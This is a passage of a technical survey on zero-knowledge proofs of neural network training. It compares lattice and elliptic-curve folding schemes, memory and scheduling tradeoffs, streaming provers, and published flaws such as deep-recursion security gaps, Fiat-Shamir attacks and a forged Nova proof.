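(1, 3, 4) = (1, 1, 0) + 2 · (0, 1, 0) + 4 · (0, 0, 1)

The prover commits to the three short lists, and the verifier checks that their commitments, 47, 37 and 60, combine to give the old one: 47 + 2 · 37 + 4 · 60 = 361, which again leaves a remainder of 58. The next fold merges the short lists.

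The prover must also show that the entries are small. For bits it proves *a*(*a* − 1) = 0, and for entries from −1 to 1 it proves *a*(*a* − 1)(*a* + 1) = 0. A wider range needs more factors. Kothapalli and Setty point out that a narrow range gives the prover many lists to commit to, while a wide range gives the sumcheck a high degree, which means more work for the prover and a larger verifier circuit.

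Osadnik (2026) writes in *Improving LatticeFold+ with ℓ2-norm Checks* that these range checks still dominate the prover's time in the successor scheme LatticeFold+. Osadnik proposes checking a list's ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, instead of checking each entry.

### Lattice folding over small fields

*Neo and SuperNeo* (Nguyen and Setty, 2026) presents two lattice schemes for CCS that work over small fields such as Goldilocks, whose prime is 2⁶⁴ − 2³² + 1 and whose elements each fit in one 64-bit machine word. This field is large enough for many quantized networks. A product of two 16-bit numbers has at most 32 bits, and a sum of 4,096 such products has at most 44. With 32-bit fixed-point numbers, the same sum could reach 76 bits and wrap around, so the developer would have to split it.

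A 64-bit field is too small for secure random challenges, because a dishonest prover could try a large share of them. Neo and SuperNeo therefore run their sumcheck over an extension field, whose elements each consist of several numbers from the small field, while the data stays small. LatticeFold instead runs sumcheck on polynomials with many coefficients, which takes more arithmetic, and its design doesn't work with the Goldilocks field.

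The work of committing to a number is also closer to proportional to its bit length in Neo than in elliptic-curve schemes. Neo's prover rearranges its list of numbers into a matrix of small entries and commits to the matrix. In a notice published by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2025), Neo's inventors say that committing to bits takes 32 times less work than committing to 32-bit numbers. In Setty's elliptic-curve benchmarks, the ratio is only six.

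Neo requires SIMD (single instruction, multiple data) constraints, meaning that the same equations must apply to many sets of values side by side. Part of training fits this pattern, since every example in a batch goes through the same layers. But the step that adds up the gradients of all examples and updates the weights does not, so SuperNeo, which accepts general equations without this restriction, is the more natural choice.

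*Cyclo* (Garreta, Lipmaa and colleagues, 2026) reduces the range checks by checking only the new list in each fold, never the running one. The running entries then grow by a limited amount with each fold, through addition instead of multiplication, and the scheme stays secure for a bounded number of folds. As an invented example, if each fold adds at most 1,000 and the commitment tolerates entries up to 2³⁰, the scheme can handle about a million folds. A training run of 100,000 iterations would fit if each iteration were one step, but not if the developer split each iteration into a hundred steps.

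Cyclo's proofs are about 30 kilobytes, roughly a tenth the size of LatticeFold+ proofs. Its speed advantage is less certain, because the benchmark code that Garreta and colleagues published times the underlying polynomial arithmetic (with a modulus of about 2⁵⁰ and polynomials of degree 128), not a complete prover on a real circuit.

Balbás, Nitulescu and Plançon (2026) object to sumcheck, which Neo, SuperNeo and Cyclo all use, because each round adds a hash to the verifier circuit. Their scheme, *ProtogaLattice*, merges high-degree equations algebraically in a fixed number of rounds, then shrinks the entries with a separate protocol. A full iteration takes four hash calls, not counting the range proof, which the scheme borrows from elsewhere. Using fewer hashes could help a lot when steps are short, but for steps as long as a training iteration, a developer would gain more from Neo's efficient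 commitments to small numbers.

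## Fitting the job into memory and time

Once the developer has chosen a proof system, it still has to decide how much to put in each step, how many machines to use and when to start proving. These choices affect four quantities that reports of proving speed often mix up:

- peak prover memory, the most that any one machine has to hold at once
- total proving work, added up over all machines
- delay, the time from the end of training to the finished proof
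- verification cost, meaning the size of the proof and the time it takes to check

| | One circuit for the whole run | One SNARK per iteration | Recursion or folding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak memory | Grows with the run | One iteration | One step and what the scheme carries along |
| Total work | The training arithmetic | The training arithmetic | The training arithmetic and a verifier circuit per step |
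| Delay | Long, because proving starts after the run | Short with enough machines | Long for a chain, short for a tree |
| Verification cost | Small | Grows with the run | Small |

Recursion uses less memory than a single circuit and takes less work to verify than separate proofs, but it always adds work for the prover. It can also make the delay much longer, because each proof in the chain depends on the previous one, so they can't be generated in parallel as separate SNARKs can.

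### How much to put in one step

A step should be much larger than the verifier circuit, but its witness has to fit in memory. One iteration of VGG-11 with a batch of 16 takes about 8.4 billion equations in plain R1CS, and Nova's two verifier circuits add 42,000 to every step. The memory column assumes the prover holds five lists, each with one 256-bit number per equation: the running *W* and *E*, the new *W*, the cross term *T* and the commitment key.

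| Step | Equations | Added by the verifier circuits | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten iterations | 84 billion | 0.00005% | 13 terabytes |
| One iteration | 8.4 billion | 0.0005% | 1.3 terabytes |
| Forward pass of the largest convolution | 603 million | 0.007% | 97 gigabytes |
| A piece of a layer | 1 million | 4% | 170 megabytes |
| A very small piece | 20,000 | 210% | 10 megabytes |

In training, hashing the data that passes between steps usually rules out small steps long before the verifier circuit does. The table leaves out this hashing. By its numbers, a step of a million equations has only 4% overhead and fits on a laptop. But if a million activations cross the boundary between two layers, hashing them with seven packed together takes about 36 million equations, and both the step that produces them and the step that uses them have to do it. That is tolerable for a 603-million-equation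 convolution, but it is 36 times the size of a million-equation step.

Shared commitments avoid most of this hashing. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) divides the proof of a trained network's output into sub-proofs, each covering a group of neighbouring layers. The prover first commits to the activations at each boundary between groups, in sequence. Neighbouring sub-proofs use the same boundary commitment, so they must agree on the values, and the prover can then work on the sub-proofs in any order. Opening a commitment in more than one sub-proof could leak information, so the prover adds enough random masking to cover all the openings, which it can count from the network's public architecture.

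The baseline, zkGPT, makes one proof for the whole model and needed 240.5 gigabytes of memory for a GPT-2 input of 64 tokens and 532.4 gigabytes for 256 tokens. Making the sub-proofs one at a time reduced peak memory by a factor of up to 8.1. Making them in parallel, and dividing the input sequence as well as the layers, made the prover up to 6.84 times faster. A developer with one machine can't get both the memory reduction and the speedup, because parallel sub-proofs all occupy memory at once.

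*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) splits the work into even smaller pieces by dividing large matrices along both dimensions, proving each block separately and merging the proofs recursively. This suits the system's PLONK-style circuits, whose polynomials become unwieldy for large matrices. With sumcheck, however, splitting can increase the prover's work. For the product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, the prover needs about 34 million multiplications to combine rows and columns before the sumcheck rounds begin. Halving each dimension creates eight block products, and combining their rows and columns takes about 67 million multiplications in total because every block appears in two products.

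A training iteration can be split naturally between layers, but each boundary then needs links for the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight gradient. Proving a whole iteration in each step avoids these links and leaves only those for the weights and optimizer values. Proving several iterations in each step also removes some of the remaining links, but takes several times the memory.

Whether a proof can be produced often depends on the hardware. Xia and colleagues found that a proof of one fine-tuning iteration for a 13-billion-weight model did not fit on a 40-gigabyte GPU but ran on an 80-gigabyte one. A slower GPU with enough memory would still have finished the proof, only later.

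### Chain or tree

In a chain, the developer keeps only one running instance, but each fold must wait for the previous one. More machines can speed up the work inside a step, but only up to a point. Sanjaya and colleagues measured zkGPT on a machine with 192 cores and saw no improvement beyond 16 threads, because the threads were waiting for data from main memory.

In a tree, different machines handle different stretches of the run, and merges join neighbouring stretches. Kothapalli and Setty point out that the amount of work in a merge doesn't depend on how many steps the two halves cover, so joining two stretches of 5,000 iterations takes no longer than joining two single iterations.

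A merge takes more work than an ordinary fold. In Nova, both halves are running instances with their own errors, so *E*₂ is no longer zero and the verifier circuit needs a third point multiplication. The prover also has to load two running witnesses, each with its own error list. Since Nova folds one step late, each half also has a latest instance, so a merge has to combine four instances.

Schemes differ in how efficiently they fold several instances at once. According to Kothapalli and Setty, the verifier circuit needs *k* − 1 point multiplications to fold *k* instances in HyperNova and *k* + 1 in NeutronNova, which is three and five respectively for four instances. Protostar, an older folding scheme, must either fold the instances one by one or incur overhead that grows exponentially with *k*.

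A tree also needs the starting state of every stretch before any machine can begin, and those states come from training.

### During training or afterwards

Training is sequential, so the developer has to run it before a tree can help. For a network with 10 million weights at 4 bytes each, one checkpoint is 40 megabytes, and keeping one for each of 10,000 iterations takes 400 gigabytes. Storing Adam's two running averages as well brings the total to 1.2 terabytes, which is an ordinary amount of disk space.

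Proving iterations while training runs saves little storage if proving is much slower than training. Suppose an iteration takes one second to run and 60 seconds to prove. When 10,000 iterations of training end, a single prover has finished about 166 of them, and the data for the other 98% is still on disk. The developer can avoid this backlog by slowing training down to the speed of the prover, but that leaves expensive GPUs idle most of the time.

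The developer can save disk space by keeping only every hundredth checkpoint, which reduces the stored weights from 400 gigabytes to 4. Before proving a stretch of 100 iterations, a machine reruns them from the stored checkpoint. In the same example, the rerun takes 100 seconds and the proofs take 6,000, so rerunning adds less than 2% to the work.

Replay works only if the second run gives exactly the same numbers as the first. On GPUs it normally doesn't, because floating-point sums depend on the order of the additions, and that order varies with the timing of the threads. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that forcing a fixed order adds 1.6 to 8.2% to the training time of a 7-billion-weight model on eight GPUs. Training in fixed-point arithmetic avoids the problem, because whole numbers add up to the same total in any order.

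Replay is almost unavoidable at the largest scale. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues calculate that one snapshot of a model with 405 billion weights takes 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and that snapshots for 100 iterations take 81 terabytes. Snapshots for 100,000 iterations would take 81 petabytes. Their design keeps a rolling window of recent snapshots and uses replay for anything older.

They also separate committing from proving. The developer publishes hashes of intermediate values during training, which adds an estimated 0.5 to 1.5% overhead, and later proves only the parts an auditor asks about. Early hashes would also help a developer who wants to prove the whole run, because they prevent it from changing the run's history later. But sumcheck-based systems work with polynomial commitments, not plain hashes, so the proof would have to show that both contain the same weights. For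 10 million weights, packed seven to a hash, that takes about 357 million equations per checkpoint. Doing this for every hundredth checkpoint is practical, and it is enough to determine the whole run if the iterations in between are deterministic.

### How often to compress

With Nova, compressing a proof for publication takes about as long as folding 24 steps. The developer can copy the running instance and its witness to another machine and compress the proof there while folding continues.

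A regulator following a run may ask for a proof every day, while a customer buying the finished model needs only the last one. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* offers an intermediate option. It combines the proofs of individual steps into one certificate per epoch (a full pass through the dataset), then combines these certificates into a single proof. A tree produces such certificates with almost no extra computation, since each branch already covers a continuous stretch of training.

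To protect against crashes, the developer saves the running instance with its witness. A compressed proof wouldn't work, because the witness needed to continue can't be recovered from a few kilobytes.

### One schedule, worked through

Take the run of 10,000 iterations, with one iteration per step, and assume these times:

- 1 second to run an iteration, so training takes 2.8 hours
- 60 seconds to prove and fold a step
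- 30 seconds to merge two running instances
- 24 minutes to compress, as long as 24 steps

In a **chain**, one machine starts proving when training starts and needs 600,000 seconds, or almost seven days, to prove the steps. Including compression, the proof is ready 164 hours after training ends. If the developer has 16 machines, 15 of them are idle.

After training, 16 machines each fold a chain of 625 consecutive iterations, which takes 10.4 hours. Combining the results in a four-level tree requires 15 merges and takes two minutes, and compression takes another 24 minutes. This reduces the delay to 10.9 hours and increases the total work by less than 0.1%.

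Starting the proof before training ends barely shortens the delay. The machine with the last 625 iterations can't begin until training reaches them, 9,375 seconds into the run, so the developer saves only about ten minutes. Handing out small blocks as training produces them works better. With blocks of 25 iterations, all 16 machines are busy within seven minutes of the start. This requires 399 merges instead of 15, but the delay drops to about 8.4 hours.

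A **full tree**, in which every iteration is its own leaf, needs 9,999 merges, which increase the work by half. It is worse than using chains on 16 machines and is worthwhile only with a huge number of them. With 10,000 machines, the steps take one minute and the 14 levels of merging take seven, so compression accounts for most of the delay.

| Schedule | Machines | Total work in machine-hours | Delay after training |
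|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, alongside training | 1 | 167 | 164 hours |
| 16 chains, then merged | 16 | 167 | 10.9 hours |
| Blocks of 25, alongside training | 16 | 170 | 8.4 hours |
| Full tree | 16 | 250 | 16 hours |
| Full tree | 10,000 | 250 | 32 minutes |

If a merge took as long as a step, the full tree would double the work, while the 16 merged chains would finish only two minutes later. A developer who isn't sure how long merges take should therefore use long chains and a small tree.

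### zkDL batches iterations without recursion

If all the checkpoints are already on disk, the developer can process many iterations together. *zkDL* does this without a verifier circuit. Its commitments let the prover handle operations in any order, so the prover stacks all products of the same shape, numbers them, and runs one sumcheck over both the number and the usual inner index. This leaves a single product of the original size. SumFold later used the same idea to merge two statements at a time into a running one, whereas *zkDL* needs the whole stack at once.

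The test network had eight hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and about 10 million weights. These are the costs per iteration with a batch of 64 on one A100 GPU:

| Iterations stacked | Proving | Commitments and proof | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, strict order | 49 s | 835 kB | 46 s |
| 1 (layers only) | 6.2 s | 282 kB | 6.3 s |
| 16 | 0.84 s | 62 kB | 0.84 s |
| 64 | 0.85 s | 30 kB | 0.56 s |
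| 1,024 | 0.86 s | 8.7 kB | 0.19 s |

Proving time stops improving at 16 iterations. *zkDL* attributes this to GPU memory, since larger stacks force the prover to keep moving data in and out. A rough estimate is consistent with this. Each iteration has about 34 million activation bits, which take up 1.1 gigabytes once the prover converts them to 256-bit field elements for sumcheck. Weights and gradients add another 0.7 gigabytes. Sixteen iterations therefore need about 28 gigabytes, and 64 need over 110, more than any A100 has.

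The proof also grows with the length of the run. At 1,024 iterations per stack, a run of 10,240 takes 2.4 hours to prove, and the outsider must download 89 megabytes and spend 32 minutes checking. Doubling the number of iterations doubles all three figures. With a single stack for the entire run, the download and checking time would grow more slowly, because the commitments and most of the checking grow with the square root of the stack's size. The download would then be about 28 megabytes and the check would take about ten minutes, but the prover would have to keep every checkpoint, about 430 gigabytes of weights. Kaizen's proof for a network of similar size would stay at 1.36 megabytes.

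The network was also well suited to stacking, which works when many operations have the same shape, as seven of its nine weight matrices do. Layers of different sizes must be padded with zeros, and convolutions can't share a stack with ordinary matrix products.

For larger models, later work kept the GPU and the sumchecks but trained only some of the weights. Xia and colleagues list 122 to 249 seconds per iteration for the add-on fine-tuning system of Liao and colleagues, on models with 3 to 13 billion weights, and another 156 to 554 seconds for commitments. That system proves one iteration at a time. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* adds a way to join steps, but neither system has been used to repeat *zkDL*'s thousand-iteration stacking experiment at a larger scale.

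### The case against recursion

Part of the field thinks recursion is the wrong way to save memory. The argument comes mostly from work on zero-knowledge virtual machines (zkVMs), which prove that a processor ran an ordinary program correctly. a16z crypto's *Prover space control*, a planning document for the zkVM Jolt, lists the drawbacks of proving a computation in chunks and checking each chunk's proof inside another:

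- The verifier circuit alone takes several gigabytes of memory, so the prover can never use less.
- Each chunk has to start with the memory contents that the previous one left behind, and enforcing this adds work and complexity.
- The final statement changes from "I ran this program" to "I know valid proofs for these chunks", which makes it harder for the public to tell whether the right thing was proved.

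Recursion also has a weaker security argument, which belongs with the other ways an accepted proof can be wrong.

The alternative is a streaming prover, which stores little more than a few running totals. In each round, it goes through the original numbers again, recomputes the values it needs and adds them to the totals. An ordinary prover stores its intermediate results instead. In the sumcheck over the gradients 1, 4, 3 and 6, where the first challenge was 10, it replaces the four numbers with two, −9 · 1 + 10 · 3 = 21 and −9 · 4 + 10 · 6 = 24, and stores them for the next round. For two lists of a billion entries, storing everything takes about 64 gigabytes.

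In its simplest form this multiplies the prover's work by the number of rounds, about 30 for a billion entries. In *Speeding Up Sum-Check Proving (Extended Version)*, Dao, DeStefano and colleagues (2026) improve on newer methods that handle several rounds per pass. With memory proportional to the square root of the list's length, their method reduces the factor from 30 to about 7, ignoring constants. Some overhead is unavoidable if some natural conjectures hold, because any prover with much less than *M* memory then needs at least on the order of *M* log log *M* multiplications for a product of two lists of length *M*.

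That bound covers only a single sumcheck, and a complete prover also does other work. Nair, Thaler and Zhu (2025) describe a version of Jolt that uses far less memory without recursion. They expect it to be slower, but potentially by well under a factor of two. In one part of Jolt, Dao and colleagues measured a speedup of about 11 times and peak memory up to 17.5 times lower.

Jolt's developers switched from folding to a streaming prover in their plans for limiting memory. In *Jolt*, an earlier progress report, Thaler and Zhu planned to use folding to keep memory to a few gigabytes. By August 2025, a16z crypto's *Jolt gets a 6× speedup* named a streaming prover as the next major target, meant to use less than 2 gigabytes for programs of any length. In October, Georghiades still listed it as upcoming in *64-bit proving for Jolt, without a slowdown*, but memory use without it had fallen to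 about 700 megabytes per million processor cycles.

Those figures are impressive for programs, but they would make proving training slow and memory-intensive. One VGG-11 iteration has 7.3 billion multiplications. Even if each took only one cycle, the proof would take two hours at the million cycles per second that Jolt reaches on 32 cores. Without streaming, it would also need about 5 terabytes of memory.

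### Hobbit

*Hobbit* (Pappas and Papadopoulos, 2025) presents a SNARK for general circuits whose prover needs little more memory than the computation itself. On a single thread, it proved a circuit of 2²⁸ gates in 1.1 hours using 4.2 gigabytes of memory, compared with 3.1 gigabytes for evaluating the circuit alone.

Its prover uses folding to keep its running time proportional to the size of the circuit. The prover splits a long sumcheck of size *N* into pieces that fit a buffer of size *B*, then folds them together one after another until a single piece is left. The verifier checks these folds directly instead of having a circuit check them, so it must read a message for every piece, and the proof grows with *N*/*B*.

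Earlier systems have different tradeoffs. Gemini and Epistle produce smaller proofs than Hobbit, but their provers are 8 to 57 times slower, and they need public parameters as long as the circuit. Sparrow's prover is closer to Hobbit's in speed, but it handles only circuits that repeat the same computation on many inputs. Scribe moves the data to disk, so it needs less fast memory, but the amount of data stays the same.

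At Hobbit's speed, a VGG-11 iteration written as 8.4 billion gates would take about 34 hours on one thread. The estimate for Nova on a single core was up to 37 hours. The comparison somewhat favors Hobbit, because additions count as gates but add no constraints in R1CS. Still, it suggests that avoiding recursion saves little time when the steps are this large.

For a run of 10,000 iterations, *N* is 84 trillion. The smallest buffer Hobbit allows is the square root of *N*, and at that size both the buffer and the proof contain on the order of 9 million numbers. A buffer of a billion numbers reduces the proof to about 84,000. If the run doubles in length, the developer has to double the buffer or accept a proof twice as long. A folded proof stays the same size, and the developer can publish one before the run is over.

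### Setty's reply

Setty, who helped invent Nova and most of its successors, argues in the tutorial *Folding Schemes* that streaming sumcheck is slower than folding in practice. A conventional prover often spends longer opening its commitments than making them, while a folding prover opens only one small folded polynomial at the end. The tutorial has no timings for a streaming prover, though, because its only benchmarks are for commitments.

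Folding also avoids part of a16z crypto's criticism, which is aimed at checking complete proofs inside circuits. Nova's verifier circuit has about 20,000 equations, and five lists of that length take 3 megabytes, not several gigabytes. The objection about boundaries does apply to training, because the weights have to pass from step to step, and so does the objection about the changed statement.

There is an awkward fact for Setty's side. The folding-based version of Nexus, another zkVM, was more than a thousand times slower than Jolt. Kothapalli and Setty blame its circuits. Nexus used 15,000 equations for every processor cycle, because each step paid for all the instructions the processor supports and checked memory with Merkle trees. *Folding Schemes* generalizes this into six mistakes, and each has a counterpart in training:

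| Mistake | In a proof of training |
|---|---|
| Merkle trees for memory | Checking a separate tree path for each changed weight |
| Universal circuits | Paying for every type of layer in every step |
| Tiny steps | Steps smaller than the verifier circuit |
| Folding in a line | Leaving 15 of 16 machines idle for a week |
| Slow witness generation | Spending longer on computing activations for the proof than on folding them |
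| Ignoring the length of numbers | Committing to 16-bit weights as if they had 256 bits |

Slow witness generation is easy to overlook. Taherpour and Wang spent more time computing the witness than folding it, so even instant folding would have saved them less than half the time. *Folding Schemes* warns that projects often adopt Nebula's memory checking but lose much of its benefit by skipping the optimizations that keep the committed numbers small.

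The case for folding is stronger for training than for a processor, because a streaming prover has to regenerate its data for every pass, which here means running the training again. In the schedule above, a pass takes 2.8 hours. Seven passes would add 20 hours to 167 hours of proving, which is bearable, but a prover that makes one pass per round could need more than 40 passes. A folding prover needs each iteration's values only once and can then delete them.

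## How an accepted proof can still be wrong

An outsider can trust an accepted folded proof only if the security argument holds for a run of that length, the program correctly implements the scheme that argument covers, and the commitments are as hard to break as cryptographers believe. If any of these conditions fails, the verifier can accept a false proof with nothing unusual in the proof file, so a reviewer has to look for the problem in the design, the circuit or the code.

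### Recursion deeper than the security argument

Nova's security definition covers only computations with a constant number of steps. According to Kothapalli and colleagues, all known general recursive techniques need this restriction, because the extractor's running time grows with each level of recursion.

The extractor recovers the private inputs from the last step back to the first. For the last step, it runs the developer's prover, rewinds it, and runs it again with a different challenge. This gives it the running instance for all earlier steps. To go back one more step, it has to treat the prover and its own work so far as a single new prover, and run that whole combination at least twice. If *T*(*k*) is the time needed to go back *k* steps, then

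*T*(*k*) ≥ 2 · *T*(*k* − 1), and therefore *T*(*k*) ≥ 2ᵏ · *T*(0)

Lee and Seo derive this doubling in *On the Security of Nova Recursive Proof System*. Three steps take at least 8 runs of the prover, and 10,000 steps take at least 2^10,000 runs, a number with 3,011 digits.

The security argument works only if the extractor is reasonably fast. A developer who could forge a proof could also use the extractor to break the commitments, which should take about 2¹²⁸ operations. If the extractor takes longer than that, the argument shows only that a forgery would lead to an attack slower than those already known. If the extractor's running time doubles with each step, it reaches this limit within 128 steps. Lee and Seo estimate that a proof following the Ethereum blockchain would need about 6,000 recursive steps a day.

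In a tree, the number of doublings depends on the depth, not on the number of steps. The table shows the simple recurrence applied to the schedules for a run of 10,000 iterations.

| Schedule | Depth | Extractor's slowdown | Proving work in machine-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 10,000 | 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 167 |
| 16 chains, then merged | 629 | 2⁶²⁹ | 167 |
| Blocks of 25, then merged | 34 | 17 billion | 170 |
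| Full tree | 14 | 16,384 | 250 |

Short blocks therefore remove most of the problem for about 2% more work. But the circuit has to keep a level counter and enforce a maximum depth. Otherwise, a developer could build a chain and present it as a very lopsided tree.

These figures are optimistic. They assume two challenges per fold, but Nova's extractor needs three, which raises the slowdown to about 5 million for the full tree and 2⁵⁴ for the blocks. A forger who spends 2⁶⁰ operations would then give an attack on the commitments that takes 2¹¹⁴ operations, which is not far below 2¹²⁸. If each level squared the running time instead of multiplying it by a constant, even 14 levels would be far too many. The formal definition allows such growth, so it covers only a constant number of steps.

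The usual reply is that nobody knows an attack on deep recursion, as Kothapalli and colleagues point out. Lee and Seo show that this leaves a real gap. They built a variant called Ephemeral-Nova, which is provably secure for a logarithmic number of steps but forgeable after a linear number. Each of its steps carries forward an extra number *Y*. In a tiny version, the rule is

new *Y* = *Y*² · *A* (mod 17)

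Suppose *Y* starts at 1, *A* is 1 for an honest step and something else for a false one, and the final check requires *Y* = 1. A false first step with *A* = 3, followed by four honest steps, gives the values 3, 9, 13, 16 and 1. The check still fails after three honest steps, but after the fourth *Y* is 1 again and the false proof passes. The real construction uses a prime large enough that *Y* stays different from 1 for at least as many steps as the security level, such as 128. Nova has no such trapdoor, but a security argument limited to shallow recursion doesn't distinguish the two schemes.

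Lee and Seo also prove Nova itself secure for any polynomial number of steps, under a stronger assumption called the algebraic group model. This model assumes that a forger makes curve points only by combining points it already has, and can state how it combined them. The extractor can then read the private inputs from those descriptions without rewinding. Earlier research had found cases where the model gives misleading results, so Lee and Seo refined it. Their proof also needs a new assumption about the hash function.

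Hash-based proofs allow a similar shortcut. A prover that commits by hashing has to feed its data into the hash function, so an extractor with access to those inputs, called a straight-line extractor, can find the witness in a single run. *Security Bounds for Proof-Carrying Data from Straightline Extractors* (Chiesa, Guan and colleagues, 2023) uses this to prove that an idealized form of hash-based recursion is as secure as the SNARK it repeats. Practitioners had already assumed this when they chose their security settings. (Proof-carrying data extends IVC from chains to trees and other networks of computations.) The result covers a model of the systems in use, and Chiesa and colleagues call its guidance heuristic. It doesn't apply to Nova, whose commitments are sums of curve points.

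A developer who proves a long run as a chain should therefore say which of these arguments they rely on. If the only argument is that no attack is known, switching to blocks and a tree is an improvement that takes little extra work.

### A circuit that can predict its own challenge

Security proofs for the Fiat-Shamir transform treat the hash function as a random oracle, an ideal source of randomness that no circuit can contain. Recursion needs a concrete hash function instead, and Kothapalli and colleagues state that Nova's security therefore depends on the additional assumption that folding stays secure after this replacement.

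For a long time, the only protocols known to fail this way were ones researchers had designed to fail. In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov found an attack on natural protocols based on GKR, including some in practical use. *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) explains that the attack works with any concrete hash function, so replacing SHA-256 with Poseidon would not help.

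The idea behind it fits into a small example. A circuit has two outputs, and the prover claims that both are 0. A GKR verifier tests this at a random point *r*, where the polynomial for the true outputs *y*₀ and *y*₁ has the value

(1 − *r*) · *y*₀ + *r* · *y*₁

If the circuit's outputs are *r* and *r* − 1, this is always 0. With *r* = 5, the outputs are 5 and 4, and −4 · 5 + 5 · 4 = 0. The false claim passes the first check, and the prover can complete the rest of the protocol honestly. The trick is useless against a live verifier, because the prover must fix the outputs before learning *r*. With Fiat-Shamir, *r* is a hash of what the prover has sent. A circuit that contains the hash function can compute the commitment to its own private input, hash it to get *r*, and output *r* and *r* − 1.

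The attack works only if the circuit can compute the hash that generates its own challenge and the cheater can choose the circuit. The cheater needs that choice because no ordinary computation produces outputs tuned to that hash.

A circuit made only of matrix products and activation functions doesn't meet the first condition of the published attack. A recursive training circuit comes closer because it contains the same hash function that Fiat-Shamir uses. But it recomputes the previous proof's challenges, not its own, and those challenges don't influence the weights. A fixed circuit that the outsider has derived from the agreed training procedure therefore doesn't meet the attack's conditions, but this doesn't prove that it is secure. Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, considers the vulnerable situations "still highly contrived", but adds that the result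 makes a general security proof for Fiat-Shamir impossible.

The danger is greater if the developer writes the circuit and the outsider checks only the key, because the developer could hide the trick in a custom layer. Some training procedures also hash commitments inside the circuit for legitimate reasons, as VeriDP does to compute the seeds for its batches. A reviewer should check that every use of the hash function has its own prefix, which adds almost no computation and ensures that a seed can never equal a challenge.

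Fenzi extends the attack to systems that generate their equations from a program. If the first challenge depends on the program rather than the equations, and the conversion is expressive enough, a cheater who controls the program can prepare an acceptable proof before the statement is fixed. Variants of the Spartan and Aurora systems are vulnerable. Fenzi proves that deriving the first challenge from the generated equations restores the security of the underlying protocol. Folding in Nova's published scheme already does this, because each challenge depends on a verification key that is a hash of the matrices. The final compression, which adapts Spartan, needs a separate check.

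A much simpler mistake is to leave something out of the hash. In the folding example with the false product 4 · 5 = 21, the cheater could pass by sending *T* = −5 − *r* if it knew *r* before choosing *T*. If the code omits Com(*T*) from the hash, the cheater can compute *r* = 7 and then send *T* = −12. Honest proofs work equally well with or without this bug. The reviewer has to list everything the prover sends before each challenge and confirm that the hash includes it.

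### How Symphony keeps the hash outside

Chen (2025), in *Symphony*, avoids putting the Fiat-Shamir hash into a circuit at all. Where Nova folds one statement per step, Symphony folds a thousand or more in one go:

1. The developer runs the folding protocol, but publishes a commitment to each of its messages instead of the message itself.
2. It computes each challenge by hashing these commitments.
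3. It makes a SNARK showing that the committed messages, together with those challenges, satisfy the arithmetic that the folding verifier would check.
4. It makes a second SNARK for the folded statement.

The outsider recomputes the challenges by hashing the commitments on their own computer, and checks both SNARKs. The circuit receives the challenges as public inputs, so it doesn't have to compute the hash. Sending the messages themselves would also keep the hash out of the circuit, but for 1,000 statements they take up more than 30 megabytes, while the commitments take up less than one kilobyte.

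Chen can prove the scheme secure in the random oracle model because no circuit has to contain the hash. The scheme also has no long chain of recursion, so the extractor's time doesn't multiply from step to step. The training step may still contain hashes of its own, for example to prove that a batch belongs to the dataset, so it still matters who wrote the circuit.

Leaving out the hash also saves work, since hashing is the largest part of the usual verifier circuit. Chen puts the size of that circuit at about 100,000 for lattice schemes that fold two statements at a time, and at 1 to 10 million for hash-based schemes.

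Symphony can't fold much more than a thousand statements at once, because the checking circuit and the entries of the folded list both grow with the number of statements. An extension with a second layer handles the square of that number, about a million, which would be enough for 10,000 iterations. The prover also has to go through the data 2 + log log *n* times, where *n* is the length of each witness. For a VGG-11 iteration with 8.4 billion equations, that is about seven passes, so the developer has to store the run or repeat it. The developer also no longer has a running proof to extend after every iteration. Chen names verifiable machine learning as an application and lists a one-pass prover with little memory as an open problem.

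### A false proof of 2⁷⁵ steps

The flaw in Nova's original implementation was in the part that alternates between two curves. Nguyen, Boneh and Setty (2023), in *Revisiting the Nova Proof System on a Cycle of Curves*, demonstrated it by producing an accepted proof for 2⁷⁵ rounds of MinRoot, the deliberately slow function, in 116 milliseconds. Computing those rounds at a billion per second would take more than a million years.

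The Nova paper describes the scheme with a single curve. The two-curve version existed only as code, and nobody had proved it secure. zkSecurity's *The zero-knowledge attack of the year might just have happened* (2023) traces the flaw to how the two circuits pass data to each other. Each circuit needs the state and running instance from its own previous turn, but the other circuit runs in between. Each circuit therefore publishes a hash of these values. The other circuit passes the hash along without using it, and on its next turn the first circuit checks that the values supplied by the prover match the hash.

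After the last step, the verifier has to make the same comparison for both circuits, using the two tags in the public part of the final instance. The original code also gave the verifier an extra instance left over from an earlier turn, and checked one of the tags there instead. Nothing tied that tag to the final step, so a forger could make it match an invented state. In a proof of training, the same flaw would presumably let a developer get a proof accepted for weights from any source.

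The repair removes the extra instance and checks both tags in the final one. Nguyen and colleagues proved the new version secure. It also takes less computing time, because the proof has one fewer instance and one fewer witness. The hard part was writing down precisely what the code did, which happened about two years after its release.

Ordinary tests would not have found the flaw, because honest proofs passed. Finding it requires testing with dishonest proofs, for example by changing one value that passes between circuits and confirming that the verifier rejects the result. A reviewer should also check the library version, since a copy made before the repair still has the flaw. Newer designs such as CycleFold, by Kothapalli and Setty, can reduce the risk because the security proof for the recursion doesn't have to deal with two alternating circuits.

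Nguyen and colleagues found a second weakness, which the repair doesn't remove. Folding is malleable, meaning someone with a proof for one statement can turn it into a proof for a related statement with the same number of steps, without knowing the witness. A proof therefore doesn't show that the person presenting it did the training. If it matters who did the training, the outsider should have the developer register its commitments before training starts.

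Small errors in the choice of numbers can be just as damaging. zkSecurity describes a one-character bug in the Inferno library's implementation of Limbo, a different proof system. To check many multiplications at once, a verifier typically weights each one by a different power of a random number *r*, such as *r*, *r*², *r*³ and *r*⁴. The faulty code instead squared repeatedly, giving *r*, *r*², *r*⁴, *r*⁸ and so on. In the field it used, 64 squarings lead back to *r*, so the 1st and 65th multiplications get the same weight and an error in one can cancel an error in the other.

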